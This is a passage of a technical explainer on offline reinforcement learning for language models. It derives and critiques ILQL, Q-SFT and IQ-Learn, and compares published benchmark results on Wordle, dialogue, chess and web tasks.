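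In the two-token problem without a KL penalty, suppose the data comes from the half-and-half policy. After "a", half the examples continue with "a" (Q = 0) and half with "b" (Q = 1). Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives τ(1 − V) = (1 − τ)V, so V(after "a") = τ. The same calculation one step earlier gives V(prompt) = τ². At τ = 0.5 this is 0.25, the value of the half-and-half policy. At τ = 0.9 it is 0.81, compared with the true optimum of 1.

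The shortfall therefore compounds. With ten such choices in a row, τ = 0.9 gives the prompt a value of 0.35 instead of 1. Good tokens also count for less when they are rare. If only 1% of the examples continue "a" with b, V(after a) is 0.08 at τ = 0.9. Raising τ helps with both problems, but it also makes V depend on a few high estimates, which may be overestimates. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) notes that the best τ depends on the task and the dataset, and describes tuning it as a key challenge when training is fully offline.

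IQL learns Q and V as separate functions because a single function trained with an asymmetric loss would overvalue the model's choice whenever the user's reply happened to be lucky. It trains Q(s,a) toward r(s,a) + V(s') with squared error, so Q averages over the user's possible replies. Only V uses the expectile loss, and applies it over the model's own tokens.

### Three transformers and one loss

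ILQL uses three copies of a language model. The first, π_SFT, is an ordinary SFT model of the data. The second is the value model, which replaces the usual token logits with three small output networks, or heads. Two heads each produce a Q-value for every token in the vocabulary, and the other produces V(s). The third model is a target copy of the value model, and its weights move 0.5% of the way towards the value model's after each update. Its Q-value, written Q̂ below, is the smaller of its two Q-heads' outputs, a standard precaution against overestimates.

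The loss for the value model, summed over the tokens of each example, is

Implicit Language Q-Learning trains token-level value functions Q and V on a fixed dataset by minimizing L = ( r(s,a) + V(s') − Q(s,a) )² + L_τ( Q̂(s,a) − V(s) ) − α log( exp Q(s,a) / Σₐ' exp Q(s,a') ), where s is the text so far, a is the next token in the dataset, s' is the text after adding a, and r(s,a) is the token's reward. The first term fits Q(s,a) to the reward plus the value of the next state. The second fits V to Q̂, a target copy of Q, using the expectile loss L_τ. With τ above 0.5, this loss penalizes V more for underestimating Q̂ than for overestimating it, which moves V toward the value of the better tokens in the dataset. The third term, weighted by α, raises the Q-values of dataset tokens relative to the alternatives, so that Q is less likely to overestimate tokens the data doesn't cover.

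The first term is the squared TD error for Q, and the second is the expectile loss for V. (Snell and colleagues also discount V(s') by 0.99.) The third term, weighted by α, comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), an earlier offline method that lowers the values of actions missing from the data. Its penalty is log Σₐ' exp Q(s,a') − Q(s,a), a soft maximum over all tokens minus the value of the token in the data. This is the negative logarithm of a softmax, so the penalty is the SFT loss of the first section with Q-values in place of logits.

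How much does it distort the values? Consider a table with a separate entry for each state and token. Let p(a) be the frequency of token a in the data at some state, y(a) its average TD target, and φ(a) the softmax of the Q-values. Setting the derivative of the first and third terms to zero gives

Q(a) = y(a) + (α/2)( 1 − φ(a)/p(a) ).

The supervised term can raise the value of a token in the data by at most α/2. It lowers the value if the softmax gives that token more probability than the data does. The value of a token that never occurs in the data keeps falling as long as training continues, because no TD target counteracts the supervised term.

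Snell and colleagues set α by hand to 0.0001 for the word game Wordle, 0.25 for Reddit comments and 1.0 for dialogue about images. In the image dialogue task, where rewards are −1 and −2 per turn, the distortion can reach 0.5, so the Q-values are partly log-probabilities of the data. The two objectives were similar enough that the cross-entropy alone could plausibly be used to learn values, as Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) later did in *Q-SFT*.

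### Generating with an adjusted SFT model

ILQL never trains a policy on the values. To generate text, it runs the SFT model and the value model side by side and samples from

π(a|s) ∝ π_SFT(a|s) exp( κ( Q(s,a) − V(s) ) ).

This means adding κ times the advantage, Q − V, to each logit of the SFT model. V(s) is the same for every token, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. V is therefore needed only during training.

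The formula has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with π_SFT as the reference policy and κ = 1/β, but the Q-values differ. ILQL computes them as if later tokens will be close to the best available, with no KL penalty for choosing them. In the two-token problem with κ = 1 and τ close to 1, ILQL opens with "a" with probability 0.731, while the optimal policy for β = 1 does so with probability 0.650. ILQL writes "ab" more often, 53% of the time against 47.5%, but its expected reward minus the KL penalties is 0.342, slightly below the optimum of 0.357. The values and the policy therefore don't satisfy the consistency equation, which the loss does not enforce.

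IQL itself extracts a policy by advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which is SFT with a weight of exp(κ(Q − V)) on each token. Snell and colleagues found this unstable on language models and attribute the instability to the high variance of the weights. An advantage of 1 gets a weight of 55 at κ = 4 and 8.9 million at κ = 16, so a few tokens can dominate a batch. On the image dialogues with a penalty for yes/no questions, where plain SFT scored −10.85, AWR scored −5.96 at κ = 4, −11.75 at κ = 8 and −12.11 at κ = 16. Adjusting the logits with values trained at τ = 0.7 scored −6.65, −5.92 and −5.69 at the same values of κ. AWR was better at κ = 4, but adjusting the logits avoids the collapse at larger κ and lets one change κ without retraining.

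The SFT model also keeps generation away from tokens whose Q-values are unreliable, but it gives some probability even to very unlikely tokens, which is the main reason Snell and colleagues added the conservative term. The SFT model's importance varied by task. On the image dialogues, ignoring it and picking the token with the highest Q-value gave the best yes/no score, −5.57. On Wordle, the same procedure scored −6.00, the lowest possible. The conservative weight was 10,000 times smaller on Wordle, which may explain the difference.

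### Why repeated backups can help

A simpler way to learn values is to predict the return that followed in each example. This estimates Q for the behaviour policy, and choosing tokens with high Q then improves on that policy once. Snell and colleagues call this single-step RL and implement it as ILQL with τ = 0.5. With a higher τ, each backup computes values as if the next token will be a good one, and repeating the backups extends this to all later tokens.

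The paper illustrates the difference with film reviews, where the goal is positive sentiment. Good reviews tend to start with "The movie was" and bad ones with "The movie wasn't", but the very best also start with "The movie wasn't". The example has no numbers, so suppose that half the reviews start with "was" and score 1. The other half start with "wasn't", and a fifth of those score 2 while the rest score 0. One-step values are then 1 for "was" and 0.4 for "wasn't", so the one-step method writes "was" and never scores more than 1. Taking the maximum over the data gives "wasn't" a value of 2. SFT on the reviews that score at least 1 produces a model that starts with "wasn't" only a sixth of the time and averages 1.17.

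The result in this example also depends heavily on τ. If the token after "wasn't" determines the score, the expectile there is 0.74 at τ = 0.7 and 1.38 at τ = 0.9. ILQL with τ = 0.7 would make the same mistake as the one-step method. A strict enough filter would also solve this problem, since SFT on only the reviews that score 2 always gets 2. Filtering works less well when no single example contains all the right choices, or when a high score was partly luck.

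### Wordle, image dialogues and Reddit comments

All the experiments used GPT-2 small, which has roughly 120 million parameters. For Wordle, Snell and colleagues initialized the model with random weights, so that test involves no prior knowledge of language.

In Wordle a player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. Each wrong guess costs 1. Snell and colleagues first built a dataset resembling the film example. A strong player supplied 9% of the games and a mediocre one 45.5%. The remaining 45.5% came from a player that copied the strong player's first two guesses and then repeated them until it lost. ILQL more often gave the higher value to the strong player's opening, while one-step values favoured the mediocre player's. Snell and colleagues also used 214,930 human games from Twitter. Those posts show only the colours of the squares,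 so they filled in words that fit the colours.

In the image dialogues, the model asks questions about a picture and loses 1 point per turn until the answers identify the picture well enough. A second version of the reward also subtracts 2 whenever the answer is exactly "yes" or "no", and a third does so for a longer list of uninformative answers. For Reddit, the model learned from 4 million comments, with a reward either for avoiding toxicity (from −10 to 0) or for a positive vote count (0 or 10). In the table, filtered SFT means SFT on the best-scoring part of the data.

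| Method | Wordle, human games | Images, standard | Images, yes/no penalty | Images, strict penalty | Reddit, toxicity | Reddit, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −2.61 | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 | −3.51 | 4.87 |
| Filtered SFT | −2.38 | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 | −0.74 | 7.06 |
| One-step values | −2.23 | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 | 0.0 | 6.23 |
| ILQL | −2.13 | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 | 0.0 | 9.83 |

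ILQL did best where the data was poor for the reward. On the standard image task, where the human questions were already close to ideal, the four methods performed about equally. With the penalties, ILQL did far better than both kinds of SFT. But one-step values achieved 79% of ILQL's gain over SFT on Wordle and 88% to 94% on the penalised image tasks, so most of the benefit came from using values at all. Snell and colleagues report the best setting for each method, and on the image tasks they tried twelve settings for ILQL and four for one-step values. This gives ILQL a slight advantage, which can matter when the gap is as small as 0.34.

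On the yes/no task, ILQL scored −5.57. A version with a true maximum over the vocabulary instead of the expectile scored −7.32, which suggests that restricting the maximum to the data matters even with the conservative term. ψ-learning, an older method whose targets use a soft value with the SFT model as reference, scored −10.05 and was hard to train. CHAI, which assigns values to whole utterances and picks the best of several samples, matched ILQL's score but took 12.1 seconds per dialogue, compared with 5.1 for ILQL.

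The Reddit scores look almost perfect, but ILQL lost variety in reaching them. Entropy measures how varied a model's outputs are. At κ = 32, the setting that produced the vote score of 9.83, the entropy of ILQL's comments was 0.18 nats, compared with 128 for plain SFT, so ILQL wrote nearly the same reply to a given post every time. At κ = 4, ILQL scored 7.47 on votes, about the same as filtered SFT, but its entropy was 8 nats, compared with 101 for filtered SFT.

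The toxicity results are better. At κ = 4, ILQL scored −0.47 with 151 nats, both better than filtered SFT's −0.74 and 81 nats. Human raters found 4 of 164 ILQL comments toxic, compared with 12 of 158 from filtered SFT and 43 of 159 from plain SFT. ILQL was also more robust to noisy labels. When the researchers randomly gave moderately toxic comments either the best or the worst label, filtered SFT fell from −0.74 to −1.61 because some toxic comments passed the filter. ILQL stayed at 0.0 because Q averages over the labels of similar comments.

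ILQL took about twice as long to train as SFT, and it needs two transformers to generate text.

### LMRL Gym

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) tested ILQL more widely in *LMRL Gym*, a benchmark of eight multi-turn games and dialogues. Snell and Levine worked on both papers, so the test isn't independent. The models are GPT-2 in several sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and other language models play the human side of the dialogues. The scores below are scaled so that 0 is the lowest possible return, 50 is the average of the training data and 100 is the highest return. Maze and Text-Nav, a navigation game set in a house, each have a version that hides the player's location.

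| Task | SFT | Filtered SFT | One-step values | ILQL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Maze, location hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 |
| Text-Nav | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| Text-Nav, location hidden | 49.7 | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
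| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

ILQL scored at least as well as plain SFT on every task. The two tied on chess, where about a quarter of ILQL's moves were illegal. ILQL scored below filtered SFT only on Car Dealer, a simulated sales negotiation. The method using one-step values scored less than a point below plain SFT on chess and on the maze with hidden locations.

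One-step values beat ILQL on all three dialogue tasks and on the chess endgames. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that full TD learning may be harder to scale to complex text. On the dialogues, however, they ran ILQL with κ = 4 and one-step values with κ = 16, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeated backups. On the endgames, they used κ = 8 for both, and one-step values still did better.

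ILQL's largest win was on the maze, where the data contains no complete route from the start to the goal. The researchers split the maze into parts and kept each recorded path inside one part. A method therefore has to join pieces of different paths, which repeated backups are designed to do. The network can recognise the same position in two recordings because the state includes the player's coordinates. Filtered SFT can't learn the full route by copying successful games, because they all start near the goal.

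### Customer-service replies

Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, trained small GPT-2 models to suggest replies for customer-service staff. The reward was 1 if the reply scored high enough on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to the human's reply, and 0 otherwise. They found ILQL more useful for ranking replies than for writing them, so they compared it with other methods only on ranking, sampling several replies from the SFT model and using each method to choose one.

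ILQL beat both filtered and plain SFT on the reward it was trained for. On a set of retail conversations, its choices passed the similarity test 28.5% of the time, compared with 26.6% for filtered SFT and 25.1% for plain SFT. On conversations about cinema tickets, the figures were 43.9%, 42.6% and 38.8%, but a decision transformer did best, at 44.2%. A decision transformer learns from text labelled with its reward, then generates text using the label for a high reward. On the retail conversations, ILQL scored slightly below plain SFT on two of the four other similarity measures.

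Sodhi and colleagues hypothesise that ILQL and the decision transformer perform comparably on this kind of task because of its structure. Within a single reply, the state contains every earlier token, so two replies that diverge can never reach the same state again. The possible replies therefore form a tree, and parts of different replies can't be joined as paths in the maze can. If a table stored the values exactly, the maximum over the data at any prefix would be the score of the best recorded reply with that prefix, and a strict filter would find the same reply. ILQL can still gain by averaging over noisy rewards or unpredictable users, or because the network generalises across similar prefixes. Not all of these gains need repeated backups, which is consistent with how well one-step values performed in the dialogues.

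### Explanations for the weak results

Hong and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that supervised methods often outperform Q-learning on language tasks. The published scores are only weak evidence for this, but ILQL did score below SFT in Hong and colleagues' own tests on chess and most of a set of household tasks. Outside language tasks, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) report in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that offline reinforcement learning often does worse than imitation and that the cause is often unclear.

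Hong and colleagues propose two causes. Squared-error regression towards moving targets is unstable, and the new value heads start from random weights, which discards the token probabilities learned in pretraining. LMRL Gym helps somewhat to separate the two. One-step values also use new heads, but their targets are fixed, recorded returns. Moving targets could therefore explain why one-step values outperform ILQL on the dialogues and endgames, but the new heads can't.

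## Q-learning as a weighted cross-entropy loss

Q-SFT (Q-learning via supervised fine-tuning) trains a language model with a cross-entropy loss like SFT's, but weighted so that the token probabilities come to encode action values. Hong and colleagues designed it to avoid both faults they see in earlier Q-learning for language models. It adds no value heads, so the value model starts from pretrained token probabilities, and it uses cross-entropy instead of squared error.

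The argument about pretrained probabilities applies only to part of ILQL. Its value model uses new heads, so it no longer predicts which words are likely to come next, although the separate SFT model still does. ILQL therefore loses a head start in learning values, which should matter most when data is scarce.

Q-SFT still computes each target from its own estimates, so the targets also move during training. The gradient of a squared error grows with the gap between prediction and target, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy on each logit is the model's probability for that token minus the target's probability for it. This difference is never larger than 1 if the target is a proper probability distribution. Hong and colleagues cite work by Farebrother and others, who also trained value functions by classification instead of regression, but with a new output head.

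### Weights that turn into probabilities

Write π_b(a|s) for the behaviour policy, here the frequency of token a after the text s in the data. Give every token in the data a weight w(s,a) between 0 and 1, and reserve a dummy token d that never occurs in the data. The loss for one token is

L = − w(s,a) log p(a|s) − (1 − w(s,a)) log p(d|s),

where p is the model in training. Averaged over the data at s, the coefficient on −log p(a|s) is π_b(a|s) w(s,a), and the coefficient on −log p(d|s) is whatever remains. The coefficients are never negative and sum to 1. A cross-entropy with such coefficients is smallest when the probabilities equal them, so the minimum is at

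p(a|s) = w(s,a) π_b(a|s).

Dividing p by π_b recovers the weight. Q-SFT uses this to store a value in each weight, with the target

w(s,a) = r(s,a) + maxₐ' p(a'|s') / π_b(a'|s').

At the next state, the ratio p/π_b equals w(s',a'), so this is the Q-learning target with w in place of Q. If the updates converge, w equals the optimal action value Q*, at least for tokens that occur in the data. Since w must also be a valid probability, every return must lie between 0 and 1.

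### The published loss and algorithm

The loss that Hong and colleagues use in practice has no dummy token. It spreads the leftover weight evenly over the other tokens of the vocabulary A:

L = − w(s,a) log p(a|s) − Σₐ'≠ₐ [ (1 − w(s,a)) / (|A| − 1) ] log p(a'|s).

When w is 1, this is the SFT loss. When w is 0, it trains the model to write anything except the token in the data. Hong and colleagues describe the second term as label smoothing, a common way to keep a classifier from becoming overconfident. They report no experiment that compares this term with the dummy token.

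The full method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the pretrained model by SFT. This model, π_SFT, serves as the estimate of π_b.
2. Start p from the same pretrained model, and keep a target copy of p.
3. For each token in the data, compute w from the target copy and π_SFT, take a gradient step on the loss, and move the target copy 0.5% or 1% of the way towards p.
4. Generate text from π(a|s) ∝ π_SFT(a|s) exp( κ p(a|s) ).

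Like ILQL, Q-SFT needs three transformers for training and two for generation.

### Both losses on the two-token example

The table gives the minimum of each loss, computed backwards from the end, for the problem in which only "ab" earns a reward of 1. The data come from the half-and-half policy, and there is no KL penalty.

| State | Token | Q* | Dummy token: p | Dummy token: p/π_b | Spread weight: p | Spread weight: p/π_b |
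|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| after a | a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| after a | b | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| after b | a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| after b | b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| prompt | a | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| prompt | b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the dummy token, p/π_b equals Q* everywhere. With the spread weight, the ratio for "b" after "a" is 2, twice the largest possible return, because p(b) receives 0.5 from the data token "b" and another 0.5 from the leftover weight of "a", which has zero value. After an opening "b", no reward can follow, but both ratios are 1 because each token's weight goes to the other and the probabilities stay at 0.5.

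These ratios become the targets for the first token, 2 for "a" and 1 for "b". A target of 2 gives the alternative token a weight of −1, so the loss is no longer a proper cross-entropy. In this example, the negative weight on "b" from examples that open with "a" cancels the positive weight from examples that open with "b", and the model still prefers the right opening. If 60% of the examples opened with "a", the total weight on "b" would be −0.2, and the loss could fall without limit as p(b) approached zero. The published algorithm does not cap the target at 1.

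### The theorem

Hong and colleagues' main theoretical result concerns the spread-weight loss. It assumes that no policy can earn a total reward above 1 and that training reaches the exact minimum with the exact expected target. Then, for every state in the data and every token with Q*(s,a) ≥ 1/(|A| − 1), the theorem gives

Q*(s,a) ≥ p(a|s) ≥ Q*(s,a) π_b(a|s).

They conclude that p is a conservative estimate of the optimal value. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, the condition on Q* is mild because it excludes only values below 0.00002.

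The lower bound comes from the expression for the minimum,

p(a|s) = π_b(a|s) w(s,a) + Σₐ'≠ₐ π_b(a'|s) (1 − w(s,a')) / (|A| − 1).

If all targets are at most 1, the sum can't be negative, so p/π_b is at least w. Repeating this through the Bellman targets gives p/π_b ≥ Q*. The method passes p/π_b back to earlier tokens as the bootstrapped value, so any error in that value is an overestimate.

This breaks the upper bound. The proof shows that p is at most the target w under the stated condition, but then assumes that the target is at most Q*, although the target contains p/π_b, which is at least Q*. The bound holds for the last token of a response, because that token's target is just its reward, but it can fail for earlier tokens. For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, every response opens with "a", the second token is equally likely to be any of the three, and every response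 earns 0.5. At the second position the loss leaves all three probabilities at 1/3, so p/π_b is 1. The target for the opening "a" is then 1, and the model learns p(a) = 1. The true value of "a" is 0.5, which meets the condition because 1/(|A| − 1) is also 0.5.

The dummy-token loss doesn't have this problem. Its exact minimum is p = Q*π_b, which satisfies both bounds.

### Rare tokens

A vocabulary of two or three tokens exaggerates the error, because in a real vocabulary each token receives only a tiny share of the leftover weight. Dividing the minimum by π_b shows how much it matters. When all targets lie between 0 and 1, the spread adds at most

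1 / ( (|A| − 1) π_b(a|s) )

to the ratio. With 50,000 tokens, this is 0.002 for a token that follows the text 1% of the time. It is about 1 for a token that follows it once in 50,000 times, and 20 for one in a million. An error of 1 already covers the whole range of possible returns.

The maximum in the target makes this worse because it is defined over all tokens, and most tokens are very unlikely after any given text. Even with a dummy token, the ratio for a token that never appears in the data is one tiny network output divided by another, so it could take almost any value. ILQL avoids this by computing its expectile over tokens in the data. An implementation of Q-SFT could restrict the maximum to tokens above some probability under π_SFT, or cap the ratio at 1, but the paper describes neither.

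### From probabilities to a policy

The generation formula resembles ILQL's, but uses p in place of the advantage. Hong and colleagues start from π_b exp(κQ*), the known solution for a policy that must stay close to the behaviour policy, and substitute p for Q*. However, the theorem allows p to be as small as Q*π_b, which makes a large difference for rare tokens. Suppose a token has the highest possible value, 1, but follows the text only 1% of the time, and all alternatives have value 0. With the exact Q* and κ = 8, the policy would generate that token 97% of the time. With p ≈ 0.01, it would do so 1.08% of the time. Using p/π_SFT in the exponent would restore the larger effect, but would also bring back the unreliable ratios.

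The formula also favours common tokens when all tokens have the same value. If two tokens have frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4 and both have a value of 1, the loss reduces to SFT and p equals the frequencies. The policy then generates the first token 65% of the time at κ = 1 and 88% at κ = 8. Lowering the sampling temperature of an SFT model has much the same effect, so some of Q-SFT's improvement over SFT could come from less random text. Hong and colleagues didn't compare Q-SFT with an SFT model at a lower temperature.

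In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) object that Q-SFT leaves the reference policy out of its Bellman equation and uses it only when generating text. Even perfect training therefore doesn't guarantee the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective. For instance, in the two-token example with the dummy token and κ = 1, Q-SFT generates "a" first with probability 0.622, while the optimal policy for β = 1 does so with probability 0.650. Clavier and colleagues also criticise Q-SFT's extra target network, its need to run a second model at generation time, and its slow one-step backups.

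### Negative rewards

Several of the test tasks have negative rewards, which can't serve as probabilities. Wordle and Twenty Questions subtract 1 point for each wrong guess or question, and chess subtracts 1 point for an illegal move. Hong and colleagues say that rewards can be scaled without affecting the optimal policy, but they don't explain in their appendix how they rescaled the negative ones.

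Scaling by a positive constant leaves negative rewards negative, so the rewards also need a shift, and where one adds it can change the best policy. In Wordle, dividing the penalties by 6 and adding 1 at the end of every game puts all returns between 0 and 1 and keeps the same best policy. Adding 1 to the original reward of every guess instead changes the total by different amounts, because games have different lengths. Wrong guesses then earn 0 and a correct guess earns 1, so without discounting, a quick win earns no more than a slow one.

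It is also unclear how the code applied the discount factor, which the appendix lists as 0.95 for Twenty Questions and 0.9 for WebShop, a simulated online shop. The paper defines an action as a single token, but if the code applied the discount at every token, a WebShop reward 50 tokens away would count for only 0.5% of its size.

### Results on games, web tasks and robots

For Twenty Questions and WebShop, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters). For chess and Wordle, whose notation is unlike ordinary text, they used the same architecture with random initial weights. The robot policies were also transformers with random initial weights. For ALFWorld, a set of household tasks with images and text, they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6, which takes both as input.

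The prompting column below shows results for ReAct, which prompts a much larger model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4V, to reason before acting. ArCHer is an actor-critic method that learns values for whole turns, and Q-Transformer is a Q-learning method built for robots. ALFWorld and robot scores are success rates in percent, and each score comes from 100 trials.

| Task | Prompting | SFT | Earlier value-based method | Q-SFT |
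|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0 | 0.11 | 0.09 (ILQL) | 0.15 |
| Wordle | −4.96 | −3.81 | −2.08 (ILQL) | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions | −13.2 | −17.3 | −14.2 (ILQL) | −13.1 |
| WebShop | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 (offline ArCHer) | 0.63 |
| ALFWorld: pick | 45 | 38 | 28 (ILQL) | 39 |
| ALFWorld: examine | 19 | 15 | 7 (ILQL) | 21 |
| ALFWorld: clean | 17 | 0 | 0 (ILQL) | 19 |
| ALFWorld: heat | 7 | 11 | 5 (ILQL) | 14 |
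| ALFWorld: cool | 12 | 0 | 2 (ILQL) | 18 |
| ALFWorld: pick two | 24 | 18 | 15 (ILQL) | 21 |
| Robot: pick up object | – | 44 | 92 (Q-Transformer) | 94 |
| Robot: place object | – | 32 | 68 (Q-Transformer) | 64 |

Q-SFT beat SFT on every task. In Twenty Questions it needed about four fewer questions per game than SFT and one fewer than ILQL, though ILQL did slightly better than Q-SFT on Wordle. With 100 trials, a success rate near 40% has a standard error of about five points, so the difference between 39% and 38% on the first household task could easily be chance. The gains from 0% to 19% on cleaning and from 0% to 18% on cooling are too large to be chance.

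A method can beat SFT without matching the average performance of its training data. The chess data has an average return of 0.21, higher than any of the four methods achieved. Prompted GPT-3.5 generated the ALFWorld data and succeeded 34% of the time over all task types, while Q-SFT exceeded 34% on only one of the six types. On these two tasks, Q-SFT apparently recovered only part of the performance that the SFT model lost when imitating the data. On Wordle, however, Q-SFT clearly improved on the data's average of −4.12.

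The comparison also leaves out two methods that need little compute, one-step values and filtered SFT. LMRL Gym, which supplied the three language games, had already found that one-step values scored higher than ILQL on Twenty Questions. A one-step baseline would show whether Q-SFT's advantage there depends on its repeated backups. Hong and colleagues argue against filtered SFT, saying it throws away useful information in low-reward examples, but they don't compare Q-SFT with it.

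The robot tasks help separate the two parts of the diagnosis because their networks had no pretraining, so preserved likelihoods can't explain the scores. Q-SFT matched Q-Transformer overall and learned faster at first on the picking task. It also beat conservative Q-learning, which scored 78% and 57%. The loss is therefore competitive without pretraining, at least when the tokens are robot actions. On chess and Wordle, also without pretraining, Q-SFT and ILQL performed similarly.

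### Larger models and less data

Hong and colleagues tested the argument about pretraining more directly on Twenty Questions. They trained Q-SFT and ILQL on 10% of the conversations, starting from GPT-2 medium and from two versions about two and five times as large. Q-SFT scored well above ILQL with the larger models, and the researchers conclude that it retains more of what the models learned in pretraining.

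The result fits the argument, and a plausible explanation is that most alternative words within a sentence lead to about the same return. If Q* is roughly constant over the likely tokens, the dummy-token minimum Q*π_b is a scaled copy of the language model's distribution. A pretrained model therefore starts close to the right shape, whereas a new value head must learn an output for every token from scratch. However, this starting point doesn't show which token is better, because if p and π_SFT begin nearly equal, their ratio starts near 1, the highest possible value, for every token.

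The test doesn't isolate the cause, because Q-SFT differs from ILQL in its loss, target, generation formula and starting weights. Training Q-SFT with a reinitialised output layer would change only the starting weights. The largest GPT-2 also has only about 1.5 billion parameters, so the test is weak evidence about the much larger models in use today.

All of this training was offline, and Hong and colleagues leave online use to future work. Online training would require updating π_SFT whenever the mix of data changed, because the target divides by the behaviour policy.

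### Return-conditioned learning

Return-conditioned learning, the approach of the decision transformer, is the closest alternative to Q-SFT among methods that use a likelihood loss. It trains a model on examples labelled with their returns, then conditions the model on a high return at inference. It needs no Bellman target, target network or estimate of the behaviour policy, and it uses low-reward examples that filtered SFT would discard.

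Hong and colleagues argue that return-conditioned learning can't in general join good parts of different examples. Suppose one recording goes from the start of a maze to the middle and earns nothing, and another goes from the middle to the exit and earns 1. The training data never pairs the start with a return of 1, so a return-conditioned model has no basis for choosing actions when given that pair. Q-learning gives the middle a value of 1 and passes this value back to the start. Hong and colleagues cite a proof by Brandfonbrener and others that return-conditioned learning finds the best policy only under stronger conditions on the data than value-based methods need.

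Conditioning on a high return can also favor risky choices over better ones. Suppose one opening earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, depending on the user's reply, and another always earns 0.9. A model asked for a return of 1 will choose the first, while a value function averages over the user's replies and prefers the second. Within a single reply, neither this averaging nor the ability to combine parts of different examples may help much, since no user intervenes and two replies that diverge never reach the same state again. Hong and colleagues did not include a return-conditioned model in their experiments, so their case against it remains theoretical.

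### Later work

Q-SFT was published at ICLR 2025, but later papers have made little use of it. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes ILQL and one-step values as the popular approaches to multi-turn offline training.

*Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025), a later paper by the researchers who introduced Q-SFT, leaves the language model untouched and trains a small network to predict how likely a proposed plan is to lead to various outcomes. The network is trained with the squared error and expectile loss of IQL, the kind of regression that Q-SFT was meant to replace. It has only two hidden layers and takes text embeddings as input, so the concerns about large models and lost likelihoods hardly apply. GPT-4 reads the predictions and revises its plan. This system scored 78.2 out of 100 on WebShop, compared with 55.1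 for GPT-4 with ReAct and 57.3 for offline ArCHer. The comparison doesn't include Q-SFT, whose earlier score corresponds to 63. When the network predicted only success or failure, the score fell to 55.4, so a single number barely helped GPT-4 in this design.

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* and argue that a single number is poor feedback for a language model because it doesn't explain how to improve. Their critic writes a prediction of what will happen next, and the policy learns by SFT from actions revised using that prediction. In a harder version of Twenty Questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way won 26.0% of games, compared with 18.4% under GRPO and 17.2% under PPO. The baselines again don't include Q-SFT. On customer-service tasks in a shop, however, a numerical critic predicted returns more accurately, explaining 41% of their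 variance compared with 33% for the written critic.

Another way to protect pretrained likelihoods is to avoid training them to represent values. *VLM Q-Learning* (Grigsby, Zhu et al., 2025) adds a critic head to vision-language models of roughly 2 to 5 billion parameters and uses its estimates to drop bad tokens from the SFT loss. The critic head is trained from scratch, as in ILQL, but the language head starts from its pretrained weights and still outputs token probabilities. The trained model can generate text without a second network to adjust its logits.

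## Maximum likelihood with a temporal-difference term

ILQL and Q-SFT need rewards in their data. Many datasets contain only demonstrations, which are responses that someone considered good enough to copy. Developers normally use SFT on these datasets, but they can also infer which rewards would make the demonstrated responses the best choice and learn values from those rewards. For language models, this only requires adding a squared consistency error to the SFT loss.

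### Inverse reinforcement learning and IQ-Learn

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from good behaviour and looks for a reward that explains it. The bare problem has useless solutions, since a reward of zero makes every policy optimal. The usual remedy gives the policy an entropy bonus of −log π(a|s) at each token, so that each reward has one best policy. Apart from a constant per token, this is the KL-penalised objective from the first section with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. The soft value becomes V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), the best policy is exp(Q − V), and the consistency equation reads

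V(s) − V(s') = r(s,a) − log π(a|s).

A good explanation gives the demonstrations nearly as high a return as any policy could get. The search therefore maximises

E[ Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] − V(prompt) − ψ(r),

where the average runs over the demonstrations, V(prompt) is the largest sum of rewards and entropy bonuses that any policy can reach under r, and ψ penalises extreme rewards.

V(prompt) is hard to compute because finding it seems to require training a new policy every time r changes. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) instead alternates small updates to a discriminator and the policy. The discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's samples from the demonstrations, and the policy learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as demonstrations. Such two-player training is often unstable.

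Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the second player by searching over Q-values instead of rewards. Any set of Q-values determines V through the log-sum-exp, the best policy through the softmax, and the reward through

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s').

They proved that each Q corresponds to exactly one reward, so searching over Q instead of over rewards loses nothing, and one network can represent the policy, the values and the reward. They tested the method mostly on simulated robots. With one demonstration plus practice in the simulator, a humanoid robot scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for GAIL. On a hopping robot, the inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones.

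### Without a penalty, IQ-Learn is SFT

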